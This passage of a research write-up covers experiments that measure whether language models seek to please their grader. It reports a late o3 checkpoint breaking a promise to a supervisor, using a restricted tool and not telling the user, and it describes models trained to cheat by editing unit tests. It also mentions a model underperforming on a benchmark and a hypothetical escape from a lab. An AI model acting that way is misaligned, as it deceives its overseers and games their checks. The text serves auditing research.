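The average rise is clear, but on the ethical dilemmas the gap against users probably shrank. The probabilities account only for randomness in sampling answers. Each copy comes from a single finetuning run, and another run could give a somewhat different rate. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 4 to 6 points of one another. However, any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so independent runs would probably vary more.

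A harder problem is that, in their written reasoning on the four original sets of tasks, the o3 checkpoints almost never mention what users, leadership or EU law prefer. When they mention any preference from the documents, it is nearly always the grader's. This weakens the defence against belief transfer. A model that recalls that graders like single quotes, but not that leadership wants double quotes, might use single quotes because it believes everyone likes them. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalls only the grader's preference.

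When asked directly, every checkpoint usually knew both preferences. A reward-seeking model may think about its grader more, in which case the one-sided memory is a symptom of what the researchers want to measure. But coding tasks might also bring graders to mind simply because graders have more to do with code than executives or EU regulators do. The researchers suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is just as closely tied to code, but they haven't run that test.

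They did check whether the late checkpoint looks more reward-seeking only because it recalls the documents more often. When they counted only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference and confused none, they still found a rise against all three rivals, with a probability of at least 0.997. This weakens the recall explanation, but on each of the ten dilemma tasks the filter keeps at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and these may be unusual.

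### A promise to a supervisor

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also taught two copies of the model opposite beliefs about who values honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty and that leadership wants the task done.

In the test, the model needs a restricted file-editing tool to finish a coding task. To get the necessary rights, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish.

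| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise are 6.7 (0.87/0.13) under one belief and 0.10 (0.09/0.91) under the other. Changing the belief changes the odds by a factor of about 68, a difference of 4.2 in log-odds. For the early checkpoint, the factor is only 2.1. With about 300 attempts per condition, sampling error is too small to explain the difference between the checkpoints.

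In one transcript hand-picked by the researchers, the late checkpoint's reasoning includes the fact that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It also includes the fact that the grader runs unit tests, which will fail if the model stays honest. The model then makes the promise, uses the tool and doesn't tell the user. Belief transfer can't explain this choice, because the reasoning includes both what leadership wants and what the grader rewards.

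The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that graders reward completion. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the other copy, which became much more honest. Perhaps the model already assumed that graders want finished tasks, which would be a sensible guess after so much training on coding problems. The early checkpoint became more honest in both conditions, probably because all the documents discuss honesty.

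The documents describe situations much like the test, so this requires less generalization from the model than applying a fact about graders to an unrelated problem. But both copies read about the same kinds of situation, and the documents differ in who rewards what. In a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures for a regulator, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

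This is the clearest evidence so far of a model using a belief about its grader against its developer's wishes without having been built to do so. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on its belief that honesty is rewarded.

### Checking the method on models with a known aim

Nobody knows in advance whom o3 is trying to please, so the researchers also trained three models to each please a known party. They put gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in a workspace where documents described conflicting wishes from users, a grader and OpenAI's leadership, and told it to act for one of them. They kept the attempts in which it did so and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the chosen party appeared to be its own goal, with no mention of an instruction. They then finetuned one model for each party on the results, using about 34 million tokens per model.

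When the models were asked whom they try to satisfy, the grader-pleasing model named the grader 99% of the time, the leadership-pleasing model named leadership 94% of the time, and the user-pleasing model named users 82% of the time. On short Python tasks, the contrastive method correctly identified whom each model tries to please. For example, the grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 points when the feature was list comprehensions.

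On the other three sets of tasks, the method still identified the models that please the grader and leadership, but the user-pleasing model scored as slightly favouring the grader on all three. The researchers attribute this more to the model than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and had learned to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests, so the user-pleasing model had the most to unlearn. It did move towards users, compared with the original, on every set of tasks.

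That explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers describe the user-pleasing model as the least thoroughly trained, and its answers to direct questions support this. But in workspaces like those used for training, it acted for its intended party 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the grader-pleasing model and 70% for the leadership-pleasing one. With 54 attempts each, these rates are indistinguishable. Anyone who measured only the user-pleasing model, without the original for comparison, would have wrongly concluded that it leans towards graders. The method therefore looks more reliable for detecting change between versions of a model than for judging a single version.

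### Models that learned to cheat on tests

Redwood Research provided a more independent check. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, with reinforcement learning on programming problems scored by unit tests. Both models learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues took no part in this training, and their documents never mention this kind of cheating.

On short Python tasks with list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheats. For Kimi, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. A narrow habit of cheating, such as always skipping hard tests, wouldn't make a model change its quotation marks or loops to suit a grader, so the large rise in gpt-oss-120b suggests it had learned something broader.

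Kimi's gap was smaller than gpt-oss-120b's. This matches Redwood's earlier impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly, and the researchers count the agreement as mild evidence for their measure. But Kimi's gap might be smaller partly because the documents describe OpenAI's graders, which are less relevant to a model from another company. Documents about the graders of Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi, would be a fairer test.

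The method can also miss an effect, as Kimi's results show. On the task with the promise, Kimi almost never wrote code that catches errors, whatever the documents had taught it, and it mentioned the relevant preferences in only about 1% of its reasoning. A gap near zero on that task is therefore very weak evidence about whether Kimi seeks reward.

### Beliefs that don't behave as intended

A model may not report a belief it has learned. After training on opposing documents, the leadership-pleasing model correctly stated EU law's preference only 27% of the time. This rose to 100% when the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone, so the model could learn the preference from those documents. In 18% of its answers after training on both sets, the model recalled both preferences correctly but still gave leadership's, reasoning about what leadership would want to hear.

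In 24% of its answers to such questions, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b tried to look the answer up in a code repository, on the web or in some other source that didn't exist, and never gave a preference.

Models can also learn something unintended from documents. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the team, describes an attempt to teach Kimi that it would have knowledge removed if it scored too well on a benchmark. In some runs, Kimi concluded that the removal had already happened and underperformed because it thought it was no longer clever enough.

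The documents for one party might also be more believable than those for another, although the researchers tried to match them in length, tone and variety. This could bias any single gap. It matters less for changes over training, because every checkpoint was given the same documents, unless some parties' documents became less convincing to later checkpoints. The researchers asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate the documents' realism on a 20-point scale. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower for every party, so there is no sign of a large shift in the grader's favour.

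The experiment tests a finetuned copy to learn about the original model. The follow-up post gives the example of a safety-trained model that learns a false password from documents and then uses it to break out of the lab. The original might have been willing to break out all along, or the extra training might have undone some of its safety training. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training to undo, but the problem would arise for any released model. The post suggests comparing the original and the copy on a wide range of unrelated prompts, which the team hasn't done.

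The tasks are also mostly short programming problems, and the o3 results come from a single training run. The method can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The follow-up post includes a guess that current models mostly want approval for its own sake, and proposes changing a model's beliefs about what approval leads to. One copy of the model could learn that graders' scores determine how developers retrain it, and another that the scores have no effect on retraining. If the model seeks approval to protect some other goal, the first copy should care much more about the scores than the second.

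### Testing probes on the same models

The user-pleasing and grader-pleasing models are close to what an auditor needs for testing a probe. They come from the same original model and had equal amounts of training in the same kind of workspace. Both have information about users and graders, but they differ in whom they act to satisfy. Højmark and colleagues report no measurements of the models' activations, and nobody appears to have published a study using them to calibrate probes.

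An auditor could run the grader-pleasing and user-pleasing models on identical prompts and apply a probe for grader awareness, such as the contrastive-pair vectors that Anthropic used on Claude. If the scores were the same, the probe would be detecting knowledge of a grader, which both models have. If the grader-pleasing model scored higher, the auditor could calculate how strongly a positive result suggests that a model is trying to please its grader. Suppose the probe flags 90% of that model's answers and 30% of the user-pleasing model's. A flag then triples the odds that a model is trying to please its grader, raising a 10% probability to 25%. That is far from proof, but it is stronger evidence than any of the probes in the earlier sections can provide.

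For a finer test, an auditor could use the contrastive documents to teach one copy of each model that graders like comprehensions and another copy that graders like loops. A probe for the grader's preference should then give different outputs for the two copies of each model, but only the grader-pleasing model should change its code to match. A probe that responded equally in both models would be detecting information that only one of them uses.

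*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, the experiment on Qwen, used a vector that mixed who grades an answer with what they grade it on. Giving matched models identical prompts would also avoid this flaw, because the grader and the criteria would stay the same and only the model's aim would vary.

But a probe fitted to tell the two models apart could succeed without detecting motive. The grader-pleasing model learned from thousands of examples of reasoning about graders, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that such training can leave traces of its subject even in activations on unrelated text. The probe might detect only those traces. Both models also tend to state their aim in their reasoning, so a classifier given only the text might do just as well. Auditors could reduce this second problem by taking activations at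 the end of the prompt, before any reasoning begins.

Redwood's cheating models would help control for the traces, because they were not trained on those examples. If a probe fitted to the matched pair also gave higher scores to the cheating gpt-oss-120b than to the original, the probe would be harder to dismiss as a detector of finetuning topics. The leadership-pleasing model would be another useful control, since a probe that reacts to it just as strongly may be detecting a tendency to please anyone in authority.

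Using the user-pleasing model as a harmless comparison requires care, because it sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Short Python tasks are the safest starting point. Training on the contrastive documents also weakened the planted aims. Across the three models, the share of actions favouring the intended party fell from about 70% to 37–46%. The follow-up post attributes this risk to storing both kinds of training in the same small set of added weights. It recommends merging the planted aim into the model's main weights before teaching the model about graders.

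Three models are still a coarse test, since each shows only whether a method identifies the right party. The follow-up post calls for models whose aim researchers can vary by degrees. With a series of models increasingly oriented toward their grader, an auditor could check whether a probe's score rises with the contrastive gap or jumps after any training about graders.
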